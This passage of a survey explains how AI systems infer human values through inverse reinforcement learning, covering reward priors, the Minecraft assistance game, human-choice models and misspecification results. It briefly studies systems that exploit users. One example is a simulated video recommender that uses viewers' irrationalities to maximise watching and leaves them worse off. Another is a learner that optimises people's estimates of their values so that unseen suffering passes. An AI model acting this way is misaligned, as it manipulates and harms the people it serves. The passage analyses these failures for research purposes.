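Independent rewards are implausible when states resemble each other. Ramachandran and Amir tried a linked prior on adventure games, in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. A state records the player's position and facts such as whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in one such fact are neighbours, and their rewards are probably similar, because the locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. They borrowed a formula from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

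P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J controls how strongly neighbours are linked (a negative J favours neighbours with rewards of the same sign), and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With this prior the learner came significantly closer to the true rewards than with the uniform or the Gaussian prior. The experimenters had generated the games themselves, so the result shows that a prior helps when it matches the structure of the task, and leaves open whether human values have that structure.

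A Gaussian prior can also relate the rewards of different states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) gives each state an expected reward and adds a covariance matrix, which expresses how confident the learner is and which rewards tend to vary together. It calls this prior a "subjective distribution", chosen before the learner knows anything about the person's policy. A Gaussian process extends the idea to infinitely many states through a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the rewards of any two states. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, formulates Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in these terms. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) gives tractable calculation as one of its reasons for using Gaussians.

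In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) require all rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, and draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a whole into random shares. Because their total is fixed, the rewards cannot all double. This removes the ambiguity from the first section, where doubling every reward and halving β changed no choice. However, the prior also assumes that everyone has the same total amount of value to distribute.

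With thousands of states, designers usually describe each state by a few features and put the prior on their weights:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

An office delivery robot might use distance, noise and spilled coffee as its features. It then needs a prior over three weights, rather than over a reward for every position in the building. In a weighted sum, each feature contributes separately, so if the staff mind noise only during meetings, someone has to think of adding a fourth feature for noise during meetings. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe another way to keep each piece simple. The learner splits the observed behaviour into groups and puts a prior over the possible splits (a "Chinese restaurant process"), so nobody has to fix the number of groups in advance.

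### Joint priors over rewards and policies

A prior over rewards doesn't say how a person with those rewards behaves. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore put a prior on both together:

P(R, π) = P(R) × P(π | R).

In the version they tested, the average reward in each state has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the person follows the Boltzmann formula with an unknown β. The prior on β is a Gamma distribution with 95 per cent of its probability below 3. The learner therefore infers both what the person wants and how carefully the person chooses, whereas Ramachandran and Amir treated β as given.

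Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared their method with three older ones, using simulated demonstrators in randomly generated decision problems and mazes and averaging over 100 runs. The policy derived from their inferred reward function scored higher than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The older methods on average did not improve on the demonstrator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suspect that a very restrictive prior held back one of them, Ramachandran and Amir's.

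The test suited the new prior because the demonstrators chose by the same Boltzmann formula that the learner assumed, and the true rewards came from the same family of distributions as the learner's prior. Neither is guaranteed with real people, and errors in the learner's model of how people choose can mislead it even when its prior over rewards is sensible.

### Values that derive from other values

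People can predict preferences they have never seen anyone express. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2023) writes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. A prior that treats rewards as independent could not support this inference, because learning that the cousin values health would not change the estimated reward for having a scorpion in the bedroom.

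He proposes that the learner represent how values depend on each other. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what the person values in o for its own sake and the xᵢ are the outcomes that o affects, according to the person's own beliefs. The impact compares the prospects with and without o:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | ¬o)].

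His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The impact is −1 − (−4) = 3. If she values the injection itself at −0.5, being vaccinated is worth 2.5 to her.

With this structure, the learner needs a prior only over basic values and beliefs and can calculate the rest, including attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx objects that an ordinary utility function can represent that Miriam values vaccination and health, but not that she values vaccination because of health. A machine that just attached a reward to vaccination might keep vaccinating her after the disease had died out.

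This is an argument without experiments, and it still relies heavily on a prior. Miriam may have gone to the clinic because her employer insisted, or to please her mother, and the visit alone doesn't show which. The inference about the scorpion works only with the prior knowledge that nearly everyone values bodily health. The machine also inherits the person's false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it should help someone smoke who would stop if they knew the risks.

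### A prior made of sample goals

A designer can specify a prior without a formula by collecting examples of what people want and sampling goals from the collection. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for their Minecraft assistance game, which has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. At the start of each round, the program draws a house from the CraftAssist dataset and shows its blueprint only to the person. The assistant has to work out what to build from the person's actions. Both can place and break blocks. Each correct change earns the pair one point, and each incorrect change loses them one.

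Applying Bayes' theorem to 10⁴⁰⁰ hypotheses one by one is impossible, so AssistanceZero, the method Laidlaw and colleagues developed, trains a neural network to make the predictions it needs. The training uses many simulated rounds in which the training program has access to the true house. The network learns to predict, from everything that has happened so far, which kind of block belongs at each position, and these predictions take the place of the posterior. It also predicts the person's next actions. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses both kinds of prediction to plan the assistant's moves. Because the network tended to overfit the most recent houses in its training, Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

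Separating prediction from action mattered. The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has to learn both at once. When an assistant doesn't know the goal, most of its early changes are wrong and lose points, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. After several adjustments, its best version built 7 per cent of the house.

They tested AssistanceZero on houses not seen in training. A simulated person, trained to imitate human players, needed about 200 block changes per house when building alone and 158 with the assistant. The completed share of the house rose from 71 to 80 per cent, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. With a more realistic simulated person, who combined imitation with planning, the number of human changes fell from 245 to 179. They also trained another assistant to imitate an expert human helper, much as chatbots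 learn from example answers before reinforcement learning, but with that assistant the simulated person still needed 241 changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people to build the same house five times each. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They had to make significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

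### What the houses assume

The dataset contains assumptions that don't appear in the game's formulas. The houses come from an earlier study whose participants could build any house they liked, so the prior reflects those people's ideas of a house and gives little probability to a bridge or a statue. Goals had to fit into 9 × 8 × 8 blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses of up to twice that size, so the prior also lacks any detail lost in the shrinking. The person's goal also stays the same throughout, although people who build for fun often change their minds halfway.

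The scoring also assumes that every correct block counts the same, whether it belongs to the front door or to a hidden corner of the floor, and that it doesn't matter who places it. The game therefore cannot represent the reward function of a player who enjoys building and would rather place the door personally.

Each of the 16 participants received a goal house from the test portion of the same dataset, rather than choosing their own goal. The study is good evidence that the assistant can cope with real human behaviour, but little evidence of how it would cope with goals from other sources.

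Part of the prior is also implicit. Taken literally, a list of training houses gives probability zero to every house not on it. The assistant can help with new houses only because the network generalises from the list, and how it generalises depends on its architecture and training. Browsing the dataset would not show a critic how the network generalises to other houses.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could train language models. The person and the assistant would take turns sending messages, and the hidden goal would come from a large collection of written descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the person, and another, given the task description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests the code should pass, some of them hidden from the person. Laidlaw and colleagues expect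 such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because it would start out uncertain and have many messages to learn more. It would also have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated person would not fool the judge. They have not tried this, and the collection of tasks would raise the same questions as the houses. If the collection left out users who want to learn how to do a task rather than have it done, the assistant would have no reason to expect them.

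### Flat priors are not neutral

A uniform prior still makes such assumptions, because it depends on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose two designers both claim to know nothing about the person. One gives cake and salad independent values from the same uniform distribution, so cake is better than salad with probability 1/2. The other lists chocolate cake, lemon cake and salad, again with independent values from that distribution. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the best option is a cake with probability 2/3. With ten kinds of cake, that probability is 10/11.

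A change of scale can also make a flat prior uneven. A value with a uniform prior between 0 and 1 exceeds one half with probability 0.5, but if the designer makes the square of the value uniform instead, that probability is 0.75.

A flat prior on the parts can imply near-certainty about the whole. Suppose a day consists of 100 small experiences, each with an independent uniform value between −1 and 1. The highs and lows mostly cancel out, so the prior puts about 95 per cent of its probability on an average between −0.11 and 0.11. The designer has almost ruled out a person who finds the day clearly enjoyable on average, despite expressing no opinion about any single experience.

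The designer can reduce this problem by making the values of chocolate and lemon cake almost perfectly correlated, which brings the probability that some cake beats salad back towards 1/2. But the designer then has to know that most people find the two cakes much alike, and cake and salad different. The learner could correct a wrong guess about cake after observing a few meals, whereas for options that nobody has faced yet it has only the prior, including any correlations the designer built in.

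### Values that the hypotheses leave out

Any reward function that depends on a missing feature has probability zero, whatever the prior on the weights. The office robot's three features do not include privacy. When employees take a longer route to avoid passing the counselling room, the robot has to attribute the detour to noise or careless choices, and seeing more detours would only make it more confident in one of those explanations. Adding more features by hand reduces the risk, but nobody knows when the list is complete. In principle, Solomonoff's prior over programs avoids the need for a list by including every computable reward function.

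Even then, a designer who wanted to say that privacy probably matters would have to find privacy in the machine's description of the world. Wentworth discusses this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values mostly concern latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they don't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. In his example, a machine tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in a distant country. The pictures probably don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as high as an otherwise similar world without the genocide, despite caring a great deal about the difference. The machine would draw attention to the genocide only if it already considered the genocide important.

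*The pointers problem distilled* adds that a machine relying only on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of their values instead of the values themselves, so suffering would be acceptable as long as nobody could see it.

This affects the prior because a reward function has to be defined over some set of quantities. "Friendship probably has a large weight" is a usable prior only if some quantity in the machine's model corresponds to friendship. A model built to predict video may contain no such quantity, or several that agree in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones. The person's own model of the world can also be wrong. Someone who leaves a room undisturbed for the sake of a ghost values something that an accurate model will not contain, and it isn't obvious whether a helpful machine should protect the room, the person's peace of mind or neither. The Minecraft game avoids these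 problems because the person's model, the assistant's model and the goal are all defined in terms of the same blocks.

### Whose probabilities, and about whom

People find it hard to state probabilities over reward functions. Most could guess whether a stranger prefers cake to salad, but few could say how likely it is that the stranger weighs privacy 1.7 times as heavily as speed. The number of values to specify also grows quickly with the number of features. A Gaussian prior over k feature weights needs k means and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 9 numbers for three features and 5,150 for a hundred.

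Concrete cases are probably easier to judge. A designer can sample a few reward functions from the prior, work out how a person with each one would behave, and reject the prior if most of these people seem absurd. The flat prior over 100 experiences would fail this check, since it produces almost nobody who likes or dislikes the day as a whole. Providing sample goals is even easier, because people only have to list things they want, without assigning probabilities.

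It still matters whose goals the prior reflects. Suppose a survey finds that 95 per cent of people are indifferent between cake and salad and 5 per cent value cake at 1 and salad at 0, and the designer uses these shares as the prior. If a cake lover takes cake in nine of ten choices, the learner assigns a probability of only 0.46 to their being a cake lover, compared with 0.94 if it had started with even odds. Using the population's shares gives the best guesses on average if the survey is accurate, but people with unusual tastes need to supply more evidence before the machine serves them well. Even odds would help them but cause more mistakes about everyone else. Which prior is better depends on how bad each mistake is and who should bear it, neither of which the survey determines.

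Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest learning the distribution of values across a population by putting a prior on the prior (a hyperprior). This would replace the survey with observed behaviour, but the people observed most would then shape the prior used for everyone else.

### Are reward functions the right hypotheses?

So far this section has covered how to distribute probability over reward functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that reward functions represent human values poorly.

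The usual reward function scores each step by the current state and action, but people care about how the present relates to the past. Two people may each have twenty pounds, but one of them promised yesterday to give it to a friend. A reward function can reward keeping the promise only if the state includes a record of it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always compare their options. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A reward function has to rank one above the other or make them exactly equal. They argue that sometimes neither is true, and they cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. If the two countries were equally good, an extra fifty pounds for moving would be enough to decide the choice, but it would not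 be enough for most people facing it.

Their broadest objection is that preferences result from reasons. Someone who wants to be honest and helpful has to judge what honesty and helpfulness require in each case. A number for each option doesn't contain that judgement, so it gives little guidance about new options. They propose to model a decision in three steps: the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

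The promise is the easiest case to accommodate. A designer can add promises to the state, or use utility functions over whole histories, as Dewey did. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's framework also allows utilities that are not sums of rewards, such as that of a treasure hunter who values the logarithm of the number of coins collected, but only after getting out of the maze. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such functions can express more, but they point out a drawback. Without limits on the functions, one hypothesis assigns 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to everything else, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. A richer hypothesis space therefore makes the result depend more on the prior.

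To represent preferences with gaps, a learner needs other hypotheses, such as a list of separate rewards, one for each value, or a range of numbers in place of a single one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend both. A learner can have a prior over these as well as over ordinary reward functions, so the objection applies to a particular hypothesis space, not to stating a prior. The machine must still act when its hypotheses do not rank two options. It can return the choice to the person or apply a trade-off that the person never approved. Returning the choice seems right for someone deciding whether to emigrate, but it would not work for a system that makes thousands of small decisions an hour. Allowing incomplete preferences would not solve the pointers problem either, because they too concern things in the person's own picture of the world.

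Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe could express any preferences, but it would be enormous and would offer little guidance in new situations. Every alternative faces some version of this tradeoff between expressiveness and usability. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Building a house in Minecraft is probably one such task.

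The objection about reasons is harder to meet. De Font-Reaulx's structure records why Miriam wants the vaccine, but each of her basic values is still just a number. A designer could add helpfulness as another weighted feature, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that nobody can read it off a state like distance or noise, because judging it involves estimating another person's goals and working out whether the action furthered them. They suggest that language models, which learn from text how people use such words, may approximate many of these concepts, although they consider the models poor substitutes for a structured account of how people think. The designer could then still write down a weight for helpfulness, but what counted as helpful would depend on a language model whose assumptions nobody had written down.

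## Assumptions about how people choose

A learner can't use behaviour to update a prior over reward functions without a likelihood, which depends on how people turn what they want into choices. Taking cake nine times in ten is evidence that a person likes cake, but only if people tend to pick what they like.

A learner that is unsure how a person chooses can put a prior on planners as well. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to the Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and 0.1 to its mirror image (β = −1), which tends to pick the worse option. If the person then chooses cake at nine of ten meals, the evidence favours a cake lover over a salad lover by almost 9 to 1. More meals can't push the ratio past 9, because that is the ratio of the two planners' prior probabilities.

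Most designers assume a single planner, which amounts to a prior that gives that planner a probability of 1. This is more confident than the prior most people would put on any reward function.

### Perfect and noisy choosers

The simplest planner always picks the best option. Under this assumption, a person who values cake at 1 and salad at 0 never eats salad, so one salad in ten meals reduces the probability of that hypothesis to zero. If the only other hypothesis is indifference, the learner concludes that the person has no preference between cake and salad.

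Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy avoid this by allowing mistakes. In the maximal causal entropy model, the person maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name these two models and perfect rationality as the most common human models in the field, and note that human data differ observably from the data these models generate.

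People's mistakes are often systematic. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) mention in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that people overvalue rewards in the near future, underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events. Someone new to the controls of a robot arm may keep steering it to the wrong place, and a robot that treats these errors as random noise will infer the wrong goal.

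### Models that name a bias

A designer who knows about a bias can build it into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, and a later essay by Steinhardt and Evans works through an example about procrastination.

Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which leaves it unchanged. Working earns her a later reward R, which shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, but Alice writes it on the last day.

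Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. A hyperbolic discounter divides a cost or reward that lies d days ahead by 1 + kd. In an invented example that ignores the slight shrinkage, k = 1, R = 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Alice values working today at −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. The next morning she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the last day she can't put it off any more, and she writes the paper because 0.25 is better than nothing.

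Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two Bayesian learners. One assumed she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, this learner was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she finished it on the ninth day, the learner attributed the whole record to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, and it never became confident that Alice didn't care.

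Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Chan, Critch and Dragan that a learner which knows a person's type of irrationality can sometimes infer the reward better than it could from someone who chooses optimally, perhaps because mistakes carry information about how much the options differ.

Modeling how people choose is difficult because their choices can fail to reflect their values in many ways. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that this person wanted a walk. If someone else keeps forgetting passwords, the learner might infer that they intend to keep resetting them. Standard models of limited information don't cover this case well, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

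### Learning the biases from behaviour

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019) tried to learn general human biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah et al. concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

The impossibility theorem for planner-reward pairs suggests why. Watching a person in many tasks helps only if something stays the same across them. The natural candidate is the planner, which would mean that the person wants different things in different tasks but makes the same kinds of mistake. This is an assumption, and it may be false, since someone may put off a tax return for months but answer a friend's letter the same day. Even if it is true, the mirror-image planner fits all the tasks equally well.

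A designer can choose between explanations that fit people's behavior equally well by assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational, or by including tasks in which the reward is known. For example, an experimenter could ask people to reach a marked square in a maze, record their detours, and fit a planner to this data. The learner could then apply the planner to tasks in which the reward is unknown. But this assumes that the participants adopted the experimenter's goal, and that they make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

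### Limited attention

People also choose badly when they don't look closely, which matters for reward models because paid raters compare long answers under time pressure. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, changes the Bradley–Terry model to allow for this. In the original model, the log odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal r₁ − r₂. Xing's version is

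log odds = η + β(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the values the rater would assign after careful thought. The number β measures how much attention the difference receives and can vary from pair to pair. The number η is a default, such as a liking for the longer answer or the one on the left.

An even split of votes can therefore mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few raters notice. Under the ordinary model, an even split always implies that the answers are about equally good.

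When raters notice some differences more easily than others, a model fitted to their choices can rank the options wrongly even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and A to C 60 per cent of the time, but they prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time because the flaw that separates B from C is easy to see. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, because B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons on average and A wins 60 per cent. The model cannot represent the fact that A's advantages are harder to notice.

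The numbers in this example also fail a consistency test. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Here the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, so the third should be 2.4, but it is 0.4. Xing applied a similar test to about 15,000 votes, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. The votes covered 32 models. Inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations that gave each model a single score, as Bradley–Terry assumes. Under that assumption, a share of 4.2 per cent or more would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

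This is fairly good evidence against a single score, but weaker evidence for limited attention. The data combine votes from different people on different prompts, which can also create inconsistencies, and the effect weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison.

Xing proves that any set of rewards fits any comparison data if the defaults are free to vary, so a learner needs assumptions about attention and defaults as well as a prior over rewards. More votes are a poor substitute for attention. The number needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with 1/β², where β measures attention, so halving attention means collecting about four times as many votes.

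Measuring something besides the vote, such as response time, looks more promising. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but their response times fell from 2.2 seconds, when the bars were equally close, to 1.4 seconds, when the difference was largest. It is unknown whether the same holds for people judging essays. A learner would still have to assume that a slow answer means a close call rather than a distracted rater.

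### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Calling Alice's delay a bias treats her wish to finish the paper as more genuine than her wish to relax each morning. Someone could reply that the two wishes are equally genuine and that she satisfied both to a reasonable degree. The nine days of data fit both accounts, so choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of such assumptions. Some are so obvious that people rarely state them. For example, if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry with you, and this is not a good thing. Others settle conflicts within a person, such as the rule that moral values matter more than tastes. Still others describe how to idealise a person's preferences, for instance by removing unconscious prejudices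 and fears, or how to extend those preferences to new situations.

A designer could also assume that regret is evidence of a mistake. Suppose 80 per cent of people who gamble against their own values regret it the next day, compared with 20 per cent of those who value gambling. Regret then multiplies the odds that someone is gambling against their own values by four. But people also regret good decisions that turned out badly, and many gamblers regret only the nights they lost. The designer would therefore need to make an exception for bad luck, which requires an account of when a bet was reasonable. Anger has the same weakness as evidence, since people get angry at a doctor's correct advice as well as at their own mistakes.

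For this reason Gorman and Armstrong write that learning human values "must be at least semi-supervised". In supervised learning, people label every example with the right answer, while in unsupervised learning the system looks for patterns without labels. A record of behaviour has no labels to show which actions were wanted and which were slips. Normative assumptions take the place of these labels, and a semi-supervised learner would combine a limited number of them with a large amount of behaviour.

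Programmers may supply some of these labels without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that this happens when they correct "obvious errors" in data. Steinhardt and Evans describe a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that turns the video into a list of actions must classify the blow as a choice that shows what the pilot values or as something else, and a value learner that uses the list relies on that classification.

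Gorman and Armstrong also warn against systems that learn people's irrationalities but not their values. They simulated a video site that picks one of 1,000 videos for each user every day and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Five features of a video relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user watches the whole video is

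exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only preferences count towards the user's benefit, which is 10 − 100Δ_R² for watching a video and zero for doing something else.

A system built to maximise viewing, with complete information about its users, got them to finish 77 per cent of the videos. Their average benefit was about −2.4, so they would have been better off closing the site. A system that picked the video each user would like best had only 46 per cent finished but gave a benefit of about +3. Among the systems built to maximise viewing, the one that started with information only about users' irrationalities did the most harm at first, and the one that started with information only about their preferences did the least. As they learned more about their users, the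 benefit from both approached −2.4.

The simulation supports the warning, although much of the harm comes from the goal of maximising viewing rather than from the knowledge itself. Knowing people's preferences first only delayed the harm. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from them. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with most of the methods above, because a planner that describes Alice's procrastination well enough to infer her values despite it can also be used to exploit it.

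### Accurate predictions and wrong values

If every human model is partly wrong, the one that best predicts behaviour may still get people's values wrong. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why. Models are trained to predict what people do, and nobody observes people's values. With a correctly specified model, good predictions eventually lead to the right values, provided the data can identify them, but a misspecified model can predict well using the wrong values.

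Steinhardt's example is a model of which drinks people buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model might attribute the preference to something else that varies with the weather, or it might move the estimated values of hot and cold drinks closer together so that random noise can account for the switching. Either way, it may predict sales well until conditions change.

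Long-term plans make this worse. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. The true account, that the person is working toward the goal, does better only if its details are almost right. Suppose the wrong account gives each day of work a probability of 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for the events of day 100. Suppose also that the true account is slightly wrong about how often people take days off, and gives each day's events a probability of 0.94. The probability of the whole record is then 0.0037 under the wrong account and 0.0021 under the true one, so by Bayes' theorem the record favours the wrong account by 1.8 to 1.

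A sensible prior can correct this for a while. If the learner starts with odds of ten to one against the person enjoying boring tasks, it will still favour the true account after three such projects. After a fourth, the evidence outweighs the prior (1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5), and further data make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones not yet observed. For example, a model that inferred that a person enjoyed boring tasks would wrongly predict that they would keep working after someone cancelled the goal those tasks served. He admits it is unclear how to train models for this, since data from those situations usually don't exist.

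### How much error a human model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate formalized the question. The learner assumes that the person chooses according to a planner f, and the person really chooses according to a planner g. The person's true reward function is R*, so the learner observes the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R′ that would produce this policy under its assumption, so f(R′) = g(R*).

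Skalse and Abate (2023) call an assumed model of how a person chooses, f, robust to misspecification with the actual model, g, if the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). They also require that f lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and that it be able to produce every policy that g can. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires both reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

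Perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification under either standard. Under the weaker standard, Boltzmann rationality tolerates anyone who, in every situation, takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the exact frequencies. Alice fails this condition because she did something other than what was best for her on eight days out of nine. Under the stricter standard, Boltzmann rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β. A wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead break the guarantee for all the usual models under both standards.

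This left open whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore replaced equivalence with a distance between reward functions. A human model is ε-robust if the learned reward function is never further than ε from the true one. To calculate the distance, they first remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and scale, and then compare what is left. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

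Their results are mostly negative. No human model in which choice probabilities change continuously with rewards can guarantee a distance below 1 if observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts. With β = 1, a person who values cake at 0.01 more than salad takes cake 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

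That example may seem harmless because neither person cares much. Skalse and Abate show that requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size doesn't help, because nearly all of that size can come from parts that don't affect behaviour, leaving only a tiny preference that does.

Any error in the discount factor, however small, is also enough to lose the guarantee. In the earlier example, a commuter gets a reward of 10 for arriving home, in two steps, through a park or along a street. Suppose a second commuter gets the same reward, plus 890 for entering the park and minus 1,000 for leaving it. Both have a true discount factor of 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. At 0.89 the extra amounts cancel out (890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0), so both commuters behave identically and the learner has to give the same answer for both. But at 0.9, the park route is worth 9 to the first commuter and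 −1 to the second. Larger amounts can make this gap arbitrarily wide, so no single answer can be close to both reward functions.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a learner is slightly wrong about how strongly a person discounts the future, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, except in environments where actions make no difference. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the probabilities of an action's outcomes. The result on discounting is worrying because estimates of people's discount rates vary considerably.

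### When the reward comes from a restricted set

The second commuter is very strange, and a designer might reasonably rule out such people in advance. The definition of robustness allows this, because it can apply to a chosen set of reward functions instead of all of them. If the set contains only reward functions that reward a single step, such as arriving home, it excludes the second commuter's, and a wrong discount factor no longer matters for finding the best policy.

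The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose the true reward function has a 0.95 probability of lying in some set, and the learner chooses from that set whenever one of its members fits the data. If the human model is robust on the set, the learned reward function will be close enough with probability at least 0.95. A good prior can therefore compensate for a faulty human model by excluding the reward functions that the learner would otherwise mistake for the true one.

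How long a prior's effect lasts depends on what is wrong with the model of how people choose. The two commuters behave identically, so a prior that gives the second one a low probability keeps its effect however much data arrives. In the example of the boring task, the wrong values fit the behavior better than the true ones under the faulty model, so enough data will overturn any prior that doesn't give the wrong values zero probability.

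Skalse and Abate show that restricting the set of possible reward functions leaves their positive results largely unchanged, so the only benefit is removing counterexamples. The restricted set must also contain the true reward function. Rewarding a single step may describe a trip home, but not everything a commuter cares about, and nobody has found a set that is certain to contain human values and also excludes the troublesome cases.

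### More hopeful results

Hong and colleagues asked the same question and reached a more optimistic answer, though they also begin with a bad case. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. For any recorded behaviour and any assumed human model, they construct a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every state. The recorded actions are also the most likely actions for this person. Even so, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible value.

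They regard this as unlikely in practice, because the person's biases have to occur at exactly the actions that happened to be recorded. Under further conditions they prove that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model.

The error in the human model is the difference between the true and assumed choice probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the states the person visits. The bound is proportional to this error.

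The main condition is strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that simple navigation tasks can violate this condition. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside all the ambiguities of partial identifiability.

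They tested the idea on small mazes and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, had wrong beliefs about the effects of their actions, or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

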